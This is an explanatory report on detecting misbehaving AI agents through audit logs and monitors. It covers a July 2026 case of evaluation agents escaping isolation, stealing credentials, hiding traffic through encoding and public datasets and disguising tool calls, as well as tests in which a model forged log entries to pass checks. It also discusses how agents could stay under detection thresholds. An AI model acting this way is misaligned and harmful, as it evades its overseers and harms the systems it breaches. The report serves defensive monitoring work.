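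Just over half of the respondents typically needed at least four hours after detecting an anomaly to finish the investigation and repairs. This figure covers all behavioural anomalies, not only those by agents. It also seems to measure elapsed time, so multiplying it by the number of alerts would not give the hours of work. If detection itself takes 12 to 24 hours, as with the detector in the Salesforce talk, the total time until people finish responding could easily exceed a working day.

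In the Abnormal survey, a security chief at a software company described another delay, which involved an AI process that had been active on a virtual machine for only 30 seconds. Such short activity is hard to trace. A team may have the network traffic but be unable to tell which agent caused it, especially if another process created that agent for a single job. Patricia Titus, a field chief information security officer at Abnormal, told IT Brew that many companies don't even have a full list of their agents. She recommends that each agent have an owner who defines its normal behaviour. That would be useful whatever product a company buys.

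A second survey concerns the language models that Snowflake and Google use to judge flagged sessions. The training organisation SANS questioned 536 IT and security professionals, as reported in Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026). Of these, 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, including false positives and confident but wrong answers. Two-thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year.

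Respondents were fairly comfortable with AI that classifies threats, but much less so with AI that confirms a true positive or judges a behavioural anomaly. The second stage of both products does these last two tasks. The survey covered AI security tools in general, and respondents may have remembered one bad answer and forgotten many good ones. Still, the results give buyers a reason to ask for the second stage's error rates separately from those of the whole detector.

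## What incident records show

Vendors that publish alert counts rarely know how many attacks their detectors missed. Incident reports start from harm that occurred, so they can show which signals the activity left, who noticed them, and how long that took. The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### How the Hugging Face intrusion unfolded

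The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, they got out through an internal server that supplied software packages. They then found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and combined them with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems.

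| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to a port sweep, a search for open services on many machines |
| 5 July | A second alert follows after agents overload the package server, and OpenAI starts to rebuild it |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face machine returns internal credentials to the agents |
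| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face machine |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A third alert reports unusual identity-related calls inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

The agents stole their first credentials about 11.5 hours before they ran their first command on a Hugging Face machine. They got the credentials by uploading a dataset that made the machine return its own settings, which required no shell command. During those 11.5 hours, a detector that reads only commands would have had nothing to inspect on Hugging Face's side. Once commands ran, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator access on several clusters.

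*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. The hourly averages below come from the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Day (UTC) | Actions | Average per hour | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 175 | Escape and setting up a control channel |
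| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | Spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 79 | Exfiltration, persistence and clean-up |

The average exceeded KavachOS's default limit of 100 an hour on three of the five days. It was below the limit on the last day, when the agents were still taking data, although some hours may have been busier.

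Hugging Face may not have been able to observe this burst at the time. It reconstructed the actions from the agents' logs, which it retrieved from an outside machine the agents had taken over, and then matched them with its platform logs. Its own systems may have recorded far fewer events. The daily counts also don't fit a Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem, which describes two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day and one day of intense activity, as reported in Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026).

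Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident at OpenAI for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package server between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The server received an average of more than 500 items an hour, but each agent sent an average of only 58 over the whole period. A burst rule applied to each agent could easily have missed activity that a rule applied to the server would have caught. A first-use rule would have detected little, because every agent was allowed to use that server.

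### Traces in commands and network traffic

One transfer closely matches the exfiltration sequence of reading, packaging and sending data. According to OpenAI, the agents downloaded a private 16 MB archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on Hugging Face.

The control channel also ran through Hugging Face. A program that the agents installed on its machines checked a public dataset for new instructions every five seconds and uploaded the results there. A network log could show this regular pattern. But these machines exist to process Hugging Face datasets, so a rule that flags new destinations would probably not have fired.

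The agents also used public file-sharing services, which have good reputations and so don't trigger rules for suspicious domains. They encoded much of the traffic, so a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. Investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. During the attack, a rule that matches on content would also have had trouble detecting the encoded secrets.

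SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, sponsored content based on threat-intelligence monitoring, catalogues 544 objects in two public repositories that the agents used for storage. The uploads took 8 hours and 36 minutes on 11 and 12 July and included stolen files, tools and command output.

Even a detailed record of commands doesn't show conclusively why the agents acted as they did. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that their goal was to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could also read the models' reasoning in transcripts, concluded that the main goal was to learn how the test was scored. The transcripts aren't fully reliable either, because agents had disguised some of their tool calls in about 7% of those evaluated.

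### How each company found out

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system in which language models sort through security data, and says that correlating several signals exposed the intrusion. It doesn't name the signals, so the discovery can't be credited to any one of the four. The disclosure, published on a Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July, about two days after the agents obtained the first internal credentials.

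Secondary accounts disagree about the cause of the delay. According to noze, several security tools produced signals, but nobody combined them or raised their severity in time. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the system did combine them and raised a flag over the weekend, but failed to alert the on-call team. Hugging Face's list of repairs fits the second version better, because it includes paging a responder within minutes "any day of the week".

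The individual events were also weak signals. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, writes for SANS that each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation. In a passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face says that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path. A detector that scores events separately would rank many of those failures as highly as the steps that worked.

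OpenAI took longer, although it had received alerts before the intrusion began. On 27 June, responders traced the port sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server to communicate. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After the alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents regained internet access the next day.

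OpenAI doesn't explain the advice of 27 June, but a port sweep is ordinary in a test of hacking skills, and this one came from an authorised evaluation. Knowing that may have made a real warning look harmless, although knowledge of authorised security testing removed false positives at Snowflake.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion into Hugging Face while investigating an alert about its own infrastructure. On 19 July, agents attacking that infrastructure made unusual calls that had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. OpenAI then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. The discovery came nine days after the first theft from Hugging Face's systems and 12 days after the agents regained internet access.

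An earlier Reuters report, carried in Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, also put the first contact about the agents' role around 20 July. OpenAI claimed the article contained several inaccuracies but didn't specify them, and its own report later confirmed that date. The rest of the account of OpenAI's response relies on OpenAI's own statements, because Wijk and colleagues did not investigate it.

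### Elastic's rules, applied afterwards

After the intrusion, the security vendor Elastic matched the attack's stages to its own existing detection rules. It used public reports and replayed the attack with mock data instead of Hugging Face's logs, and it doesn't claim complete coverage. Elastic doesn't organise its rules by the four signals, so the last column here is an interpretation.

| Stage | What the rules look for | Closest signal |
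|---|---|---|
| First commands on a data-processing machine | A server program that starts a shell or download tool | Unusual commands |
| Collecting credentials | Searches of files and settings for secrets | Exfiltration signature, first step |
| Using credentials | A key used from a new source, or rapid reads of many secrets | Unusual commands, command bursts |
| Control and transfer | Encoding followed by a connection, or contact with an unusual domain | Exfiltration signature |

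Judging by their names, none of the rules concerns the time of day.

The first row is the most convincing because a program that normally processes datasets has little reason to start a shell. A rule that flags shells started by such a program could be fairly precise on these machines.

Several other rules fit the case poorly. Some require an AI tool among a command's parent processes, but the agents ran outside Hugging Face, and their commands on its systems came from the company's own data-processing program. These rules could apply at OpenAI if they covered its internal test software. Another rule looks for AI tools that access sensitive files, but it doesn't yet detect reads on Linux.

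Elastic also lists signs that an agent rather than a person is at work, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded or following a skilled step with a malformed command. These signs could help an investigator at a company that doesn't expect agents on its machines. They have little value for a team that monitors its own agents, because legitimate agents make the same mistakes.

The exercise shows that Elastic has rules for this kind of behaviour, but not that the rules would have shortened the two days, since Hugging Face's tools also produced signals. Elastic also doesn't report how often the rules would have fired on the same machines in an ordinary week.

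### GTG-1002

Another of Elastic's examples of agents carrying out conventional attacks comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

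The request rate is the clearest of the four signals in this case. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands per second, then corrected this a day later. Even two requests per second, if sustained, would be 7,200 an hour, compared with an average of 320 actions an hour on the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion. The figures aren't equivalent, because one is a peak rate of requests to a model and the other is a daily average of reconstructed actions. Still, a fixed hourly limit would have caught a sustained rate like this.

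The campaign also included large-scale data collection. At one technology company, Claude queried databases, extracted the results and sorted them by their intelligence value. The queries and extraction could appear in the victim's logs, but the sorting would be visible mainly to those who could read the model's inputs and outputs, which Anthropic could do and the victims presumably could not.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent and banning accounts. The company doesn't say when the campaign began or exactly which signal exposed it, so the time to discovery is unknown. The attackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. A detector that relied on the stated purpose could have classified the work as authorised.

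### The Medicare portal

Discovery took much longer in an Australian case, between one and three months. An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it in August. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* reports that the agent had been conducting research and that the case became public in September.

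With such a delay, a team that keeps audit logs for 30 days would have deleted the relevant records before anyone knew to look for them. If the agent had used the portal again in July, a rule that flags only first uses might have missed it.

Zack Korman, the head of an AI security company, told ITPro that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this". He was speaking about the recent incidents in general, and he sells a related service. His remark fits the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI later reconstructed much of the activity from its own records. ITPro gives no commands, request counts or transfers for the portal case, so it isn't possible to tell which signals were present.

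### The four signals compared

In this table, "reported" means that a published account describes the signal or closely matching activity. "Absent" would mean that investigators looked for a signal and didn't find it.

| Case | Off-hours execution | Unusual commands | Exfiltration signatures | Command bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Not stated | Reported, for identity-related calls inside OpenAI | Reported | Reported |
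| GTG-1002 | Not stated | Not stated | Reported | Reported |
| Medicare portal | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Off-hours execution is "not stated" for Hugging Face, even though the agents spread through its systems over a weekend. No account gives the normal hours of the machines that process datasets, and they may well run every day. The weekend may have mattered more for the response, as in Darktrace's ransomware cases. All three of OpenAI's alerts also came on a Saturday or Sunday, although OpenAI doesn't cite this as a cause of delay.

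No cell in the table is marked "absent". Investigators describe what they found and rarely list the signals they looked for but didn't find, so the table can't provide a false-negative rate for any signal.

These cases are also known only because someone found them, and noisy attacks are easier to find. The alert of 5 July came after agents had made so many requests that a server failed. An agent that made one transfer to a permitted service would be less likely to appear in an incident report, so bursts may look more typical of harmful activity than they are. According to ITPro, OpenAI and Anthropic may have tens of thousands of possible breaches by agents to investigate. If even a small share are real, these three cases are a tiny and unrepresentative sample.

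The earlier signals also look clearer in hindsight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response, but it doesn't publish how many similar alerts its responders received from harmless evaluations. If every dangerous run caused a port-sweep alert and half of the harmless ones did too, an alert would only double the odds that a run was dangerous.

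OpenAI's claim about its new monitoring has the same gap. OpenAI says the system, which reads the models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It doesn't say how many other runs the system would have flagged that week. Wijk and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison by reporting that the evaluations launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board. Estimating precision would also require running the detector on the agents that didn't use the board.

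## Flags inside the audit record compared with separate monitoring

By one account of the Hugging Face intrusion, a detector raised a flag over the weekend but failed to notify the on-call team. Even a correct flag helps only if someone reads it in time, which depends on when the system computes the flag, where it stores the flag and whom it notifies.

### Three ways to produce a flag

With inline scoring, the harness scores each command as it writes the audit record and stores the score in that record. If the agent refs-agent-3 from the earlier example runs `scripts/sync_cache.sh` at 02:14, the harness looks up the agent's baseline, calculates a value for each signal, compares each value with a threshold, and writes the command and the scores as one entry. If the harness calculates the scores before the command starts, it can also ask for approval or refuse to run the command. Otherwise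 the scores have no effect until somebody opens the record.

An on-demand scan computes nothing when a record is written. KavachOS uses this design, with no background process and no alerts. A person or a scheduled job calls a scan function, which by default reads the last 24 hours of the audit log and returns a list of findings. Each finding has a type, a severity, a count of matching events, the time of the scan and the log entries it is based on. The scan keeps no state, so a team that wants a history of findings has to save them.

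AEBA, the draft framework whose composite score combines four components, puts the scoring in a separate analyser. Sharif describes these steps:

1. The host runtime, which roughly corresponds to the harness, turns each action into a signed event. The event has a sequence number and a digest of the agent's previous event.
2. A collector checks the signature, removes duplicates and forwards the event.
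3. The analyser compares the event with baselines and detection rules.
4. If an alert is necessary, the analyser creates a new event, signs it and sends it to a recipient such as a security team.
5. If someone confirms that the agent misbehaved, a trust registry publishes a signed notice that revokes the agent's identity.

The original event doesn't change. AEBA therefore keeps the detector's judgement apart from the record of the action, as Denning's model did.

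| | Inline score | Scan on request | Separate analyser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of scoring | When the harness writes the record | When someone starts a scan | After the event arrives |
| Later commands it can use | None | Any before the scan | Any within the rule's time window |
| Place of the finding | The audit record | The reply to whoever started the scan | A new signed event |
| Notification | None by default | None by default | An alert |

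### What a scored record needs

This is how a harness could score the script that stole SSH keys. The values are invented except the rarity score, which comes from applying the earlier formula to a type of command the agent hasn't run in 10,000 past commands.

| Field | Example value |
|---|---|
| Record | 7f3a-112, `scripts/sync_cache.sh` |
| Time of scoring | 2026-09-14 02:14:07 UTC, before execution |
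| Off-hours execution | 0 past calls between 01:00 and 04:00 UTC; flag at 0 |
| Unusual command | 13.4 bits; flag above 12 |
| Command burst | 6 calls in the past hour; flag above 100 |
| Exfiltration signature | No match in the command text |
| Detector version | 3.2 |
| Baseline version | refs-agent-3, 13 September 2026 |
| Flags | Off-hours execution, unusual command |

A reviewer can use the signal values to judge how strong the evidence is. Here the burst count is far below its limit, and the rarity score is only slightly above its threshold. The values also let a team apply a new threshold to old records without repeating the calculation.

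Whether a command is flagged depends on the thresholds. With a rarity threshold of 14 bits, the same script would not be flagged as unusual, and a reviewer who didn't know the threshold might take it for a familiar command.

The detector version identifies the scoring formula and how commands are normalised. If version 3.3 replaced every script name with a generic token, it could treat `sync_cache.sh` like any other script and score it much lower.

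The baseline version is necessary because a rarity score also depends on the length of the agent's history. A team has to keep its old baselines too, since a version number is no help if newer data has overwritten the baseline it refers to.

A "no match" result for exfiltration is accurate but could mislead, because the theft happened inside the script. The record should therefore show what each rule examined, as this one does. It should also distinguish a value of zero from a calculation that failed, for example because the median absolute deviation was zero.

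### How placement changes the errors

A false flag in an audit record doesn't interrupt anyone. Suppose a signal flags 2% of harmless commands, and a reviewer is investigating a session with 500 harmless commands and one harmful one. About 10 of the harmless commands will be flagged, or usually between 4 and 16 if false flags occur independently. If the signal also flags the harmful command, the reviewer can start with about 11 records instead of 501.

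The same signal would be useless as a source of alerts. At the hypothetical company with 1,000,000 commands a day, it would produce about 20,000 false alerts a day. Checking them at five minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours.

Although a false flag in the audit record does little harm, there is a risk that nobody reads a true one. If the agent's work looks successful, reviewers may never have a reason to open its records. The harm then continues even though the detector was right, and counting the unread flag as a detection would make the false-negative rate look lower than it was in practice. Reviewers can also put too much trust in the absence of a flag. If the signal misses the harmful command, someone who checks only the 10 flagged records will find nothing wrong.

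Flags can also miss the early steps of a suspicious sequence, because a score fixed at write time can't take later commands into account. Suppose an agent reads a `.env` file at 14:02, compresses a folder at 14:05 and uploads the archive to a new host at 14:09. Reading and compressing files are routine, so the first two records get low scores. The pattern is complete only at 14:09, so only the third record can contain the match. A reviewer who filters for flags would see the upload but not the read that makes it serious. The third record should therefore list the identifiers of the other two.

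A harness that scores a command before execution lacks the exit code, the amount of output and perhaps the destination. Scoring after execution can use this information but cannot stop the command. A harness can score at both points if it writes one record before the command runs and another after.

A scan on request can use the whole sequence, but its delay depends on the schedule. With one scan a day at 09:00, the command from 02:14 would go unchecked for almost seven hours, and one from 09:01 would go unchecked until the next morning. KavachOS describes the burst rule as counting calls "in the last hour". If that means the hour before the scan, the 09:00 scan would also miss a burst at 02:00, even though it reads 24 hours of logs.

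A limit on the number of records can also make a scan incomplete. An example query from KavachOS for finding agents with many denied calls returns at most 5,000 entries from the past day. The hypothetical company would produce that many in about seven minutes.

False positives do the most harm when software acts on them automatically. Another KavachOS example revokes an agent after the system denies at least three of its calls within an hour for insufficient permissions. Revocation is permanent, so an agent that retried one forbidden call twice would have to be replaced. A separate analyser can also be slow to stop an agent. In AEBA, Sharif recommends that systems rely on a stored revocation status for no more than 24 hours in critical uses and 7 days in others, so some could keep accepting a revoked agent until the stored status expires.

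### Rescoring and deletion in a hash chain

A hash chain is a log in which each entry contains a digest of the previous one. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a hash-chained log format for AI agents. Each digest covers the complete previous record, including its optional fields, so it would also cover an anomaly score stored in that record.

Suppose a team finds a fault in its detector and corrects the score in record 400. The digest of that record no longer matches the one stored in record 401. Under the proposed rules, software that verifies the chain must treat the log as tampered with, even though the correction was legitimate.

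Rescoring therefore requires a new entry linked to record 400. It should contain the new score, the new detector and baseline versions, the time and the reason. Both scores remain in the log, so an investigator can see what the detector reported in March and what it would report in June. Someone who opens only record 400 will see only the old score, unless the viewing software also looks for later entries about it.

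In the proposed format, a session should end with a closing record that contains a digest of the whole session. A correction made months later would then have to go into a new session that refers to the old one.

Deleting personal data breaks the chain in the same way. Sharif replaces a deleted record with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's identifier, time and original digest but not its content. The next record still matches the original digest, so verification software can accept the gap. But the chain doesn't protect the tombstone's own text, such as the reason for the deletion. Someone who controls the log could replace an inconvenient record with a tombstone and cite a privacy request. To detect this, an auditor would need a separate list of genuine requests.

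Keeping sensitive text outside the chained entry avoids the broken link. The harness stores the command separately, together with a random value, and puts only a digest of the two in the chain. To redact the command, the team deletes the text and the random value. The chained entry doesn't change, so verification still works. Commands are often predictable, so without the random value someone could hash likely commands such as `cat .env` until one matched the digest.

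After such a deletion, nobody can rescore the command, so the scores in the original entry may be the only remaining evidence that it was unusual. This is an advantage of inline scoring.

### A verified log can be incomplete

A hash chain can show that nobody has changed the entries since the harness wrote them (integrity), but not that every action has an entry (completeness). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) treats these as separate conditions and gives a hypothetical example. An agent's log is signed and its hash chain is valid, but it lists three external emails with attachments while the company's mail gateway lists four, so one email is missing from the log.

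An agent might send two approved emails and log both. It might also send a third email without approval and omit it from the log. The log would be identical in both cases, with the same digests and signatures, so no method that reads only the log can distinguish them. A gateway that all email must pass through can distinguish the two cases.

However, the gateway doesn't establish who sent the fourth email in Zhao's case. It came from the agent's account, but a person may have used the same account, so Zhao doesn't decide who sent it until another record identifies the sender.

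As evidence, Zhao cites *Hearsay*, a preprint by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026). They added a hash chain to the log of aider, the harness of a coding agent, and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain detected none of these 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness detected all of them.

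The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs because the harness calculated the digests from the records it had already falsified. This result follows from how a hash chain works, so it isn't an estimate of how often chains fail.

Dai and colleagues built the outside log by sending all traffic between the harness and the model through a logging proxy and recording every process that started and every file that changed. They then checked for items in the outside log that were missing from the harness's record, which indicates an omission. They also checked for items in the harness's record that were missing from the outside log, which indicates a fabrication or a changed entry.

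The researchers call the 28 runs their easiest test, because they knew in advance what was false. They also made copies of ordinary records and removed, changed or added one item in each:

| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harness writes false records | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| Altered copies, with the original for comparison | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
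| Altered copies, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exceptions |
| New runs with another company's model, rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The last row is the most convincing. The single false flag in the row above it is hard to interpret because the researchers wrote some of the exceptions after reading the records. The 37 false flags from the original rules better indicate what a team might see when it first connects a new harness.

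These alterations affected messages, tool-call arguments and tool outputs, not anomaly scores. But a detector can't score a command that has no record, and will wrongly score a command the harness recorded falsely.

Careful reading is a poor substitute for an outside log. When Dai and colleagues tested readers without such a log, the most accurate model detected 49% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, detected 37% and wrongly suspected 10%.

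The outside log also revealed an unintended gap in the harness's own log. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, the harness rejected them all, asked for one and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections of this or a similar kind occurred in 19 of 28 runs with one of the models. The rejected calls never ran, so the harness's log wasn't missing any executed commands, but a detector that used it to count failed attempts would undercount them.

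An outside log can also be incomplete. In this design, it recorded the exit code of a run's last command but not the output, because the harness never sent that output back to the model. An operator who controls the outside log could falsify it. To check for this, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in the last test, and every copy matched the log.

### Records lost under load

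A log can also be incomplete because the software can't write fast enough. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a system in which one component proposes an action, another approves it, a third carries it out and a fourth audits the log. The log was complete when actions ran one after another, but records disappeared without any error message when several processes wrote at the same time.

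The last column below shows what this would mean for a detector that flags 90% of the harmful commands it receives, if the losses are random:

| Simultaneous writers | Records lost | Harmful commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.7% | 81% |
| 4 | 21.9% | 70% |
| 8 | 31.3% | 62% |

Lost records also reduce burst counts. At the highest loss rate, the agent that made 90 calls in an earlier example would appear to have made 62. That is below the threshold of 69 for users, assuming the baseline came from quieter days with few losses. Several processes are likely to write at once during a burst, so this kind of loss could hide the activity that the signal is meant to detect.

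Jing fixed the problem by letting only one process write at a time and waiting until each record was on the disk. This reduced the loss to zero in five repetitions with up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A write that had taken 0.2 milliseconds would now take 0.9, which hardly matters for a command that runs for seconds but could matter for a kernel log with thousands of events a second.

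The log also had damaged lines, which the reading software skipped without a warning. Jing recommends a separate check that counts them. A hash chain would reveal some such losses, but not the loss of a record before the next entry linked to it.

Searching a long log takes time as well. In a log of 50,000 lines, finding the oldest record took 676 milliseconds and finding a recent one took 164. After Jing changed the search to start from the end of the log, the times fell to 228 and 0.83 milliseconds. An inline scorer that read its full history before every command would cause similar delays, so it needs a stored summary of the baseline, whereas a daily scan has time to read everything.

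All these measurements come from one Windows computer, and other storage systems may lose fewer records. A team can repeat the test by having several processes write numbered records and counting the ones that arrive.

### Risk scores in the Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* has an optional `risk_score` field, from 0 to 1, which Sharif defines as the agent's own assessment of how risky an action is. An anomaly score instead measures how far the action departs from a baseline or how strongly it matches a rule. If a planted instruction has led the model to classify an upload as a routine backup, the model will probably give the upload a low risk score.

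The format has no mandatory or optional fields for an anomaly score, signal values, threshold, detector version or baseline version. It does include the version of the agent, and optionally the model, which would help to explain a sudden change in behaviour. A team could add its own fields to the details of an action, but another company's software might not be able to interpret them.

The format also limits what an outside analyser could calculate, because it prohibits raw input and output in the record and stores a tool's parameters only as a hash. The analyser could still calculate off-hours and burst signals. For unusual commands and exfiltration signatures, either the harness would have to calculate the scores before hashing, or the team would have to keep the raw text in a separate, restricted store, which the draft permits.

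This seems inconsistent with AEBA. Sharif describes AEBA events as a subtype of the Agent Audit Trail format, but the example AEBA event contains the payment service, amount and currency in plain text.

Sharif updated both drafts in August 2026:

| Draft | Latest version | Expires | Intended status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit Trail | 19 August 2026 | 19 February 2027 | Standard |
| AEBA | 26 August 2026 | 27 February 2027 | Information only |

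Neither draft is a standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force listed the first versions of AEBA and *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) as individual drafts with no assigned publication stream, so each draft's intended status is only its author's proposal. The August version of *Agent Audit Trail* still gives August 2026 as the start of the European Union's logging duties for high-risk AI systems, but according to Zhao, an amendment has moved these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

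### The case for inline scoring

The strongest argument for scoring in the harness is that the harness has the user's request, the approvals and the earlier steps of the task. Snowflake's reviewers relied on such information to recognise authorised work. A separate monitor can use this context only if the harness sends it. The harness may not do so by default, and sending it may raise privacy concerns.

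Keeping the score with the command also leaves only one store to search and protect, and nobody has to match two logs by time. Deployment is simple because the harness already writes the record. Scoring also continues if the network fails. For a small team whose agents run on a few laptops, these advantages may well be decisive.

An inline score is only as trustworthy as the harness. If a fault or an attacker makes the harness skip a command, both the record and the score are missing. An agent with a shell may also be able to reach the log directly. Jing placed the log outside the area where the agent could write and relied on a sandbox to enforce that boundary. In 1 of 66 attacks that could test the sandbox, it let the agent delete a file outside its workspace because the file was on a different disk volume. The command returned exit code 0 and no warning. The file was a decoy, but a log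 on that volume might have been just as exposed.

### The case for separate monitoring

A separate monitor can combine the activity of many agents, so it could detect a burst like the one on OpenAI's package server, which was spread across about 1,200 agents. It can also notify the people on duty, and a compromised agent machine can't delete alerts that the monitor has already stored elsewhere.

A separate analyser can also keep its thresholds secret. An agent that knows its burst threshold is 78 calls can stop at 77 to avoid being flagged. AEBA prohibits analysers from revealing thresholds to agents and recommends adding some randomness, so that an agent can't work them out by testing. Because the thresholds then vary, the analyser should store the exact threshold it used in each finding. Otherwise, nobody will be able to explain why it flagged only one of two identical commands.

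Dai and colleagues provide some evidence on how much secrecy matters, though for their log comparison rather than an anomaly threshold. They gave a model the checking rules and the outside log, and asked it to add false entries that the checks would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed. But the model found another method, copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, which passed the checks in all 35 attempts. A one-line change to the rules then stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, even though the model had been told about the change. A good rule can therefore work without secrecy, while a numerical limit depends on it much more. Many vendors publish their default limits, so a team that wants to keep its limits secret has to change them.

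Even when a separate component analyses the events in AEBA, they still come from the host runtime. Gaps in the sequence numbers reveal events that someone deleted later or blocked on the way to the collector. But if the runtime never creates an event for a command, the next event takes the next number and leaves no gap. Sharif also allows an implementation to combine the roles, so one program could run the agent, collect its events and judge them. In *Agent Audit Trail*, by contrast, Sharif recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the records once an outside authority has verified the agent's identity.

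A monitor also depends on receiving events promptly. AEBA recommends rejecting events more than 300 seconds old unless the team has a procedure for late ones. Without that procedure, a ten-minute network failure could leave a gap in the monitoring, and an attacker might cause such a failure deliberately.

### A combined design

The two designs have different weaknesses, so a team can use inline scores for investigations and a separate monitor for alerts:

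1. The harness writes each command with its context and calculates simple signals. It stores the values, thresholds and versions in the record.
2. A network proxy and a kernel logger, both outside the agent's control, record connections and processes independently.
3. The harness and the outside loggers send their records to a separate monitor, with a shared identifier for each tool call where possible.
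4. The monitor compares the records in both directions. A process without a matching command may indicate an omission, and a command without a matching process may indicate a false entry.
5. The monitor scores sequences and activity across agents. It signs its findings, links them to the original records and sends alerts only for the strongest.
6. The monitor regularly sends the latest digest of the log to another organisation, so that nobody can later rewrite the whole chain unnoticed.

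Step 4 needs exceptions for commands built into the shell and for software builds, where the two kinds of log normally differ. Step 1 should keep alert thresholds out of the record if the agent can read it.

In the key-theft example, the harness would flag the script as off-hours and unusual but not detect the exfiltration. The kernel logger would record `curl` opening the key file, and the proxy would record the connection to a new host. The monitor could combine these into one alert about the theft, linked to the harness's record of the user's request.

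The available measurements give a rough idea of the costs:

| Part of the design | Cost |
|---|---|
| Second record | At least 1.08 times the storage of the original records, and 2.78 times as Dai and colleagues stored it |
| Reliable writing with several processes | About 4.5 times the delay per write in the test by Jing |
| Comparison of the records | 15 to 26 lines of code for each log format, plus exceptions for normal differences |
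| Alerts | Review time, which depends on the threshold |
| Privacy | A second store of possibly sensitive data, with its own access and deletion rules |

Dai and colleagues compared their outside log with full transcripts of each run, which are already large, so the storage ratio could be much higher for short audit records. Zhao recommends including only the fields needed for the check in the second record, which would reduce storage and privacy risk.

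A team that can't build everything at once should probably start with the second record, even before it has a good detector, because it can score complete records later with better rules but can't recover a command that nobody recorded. The team should add alerts only when someone is available to respond to them.
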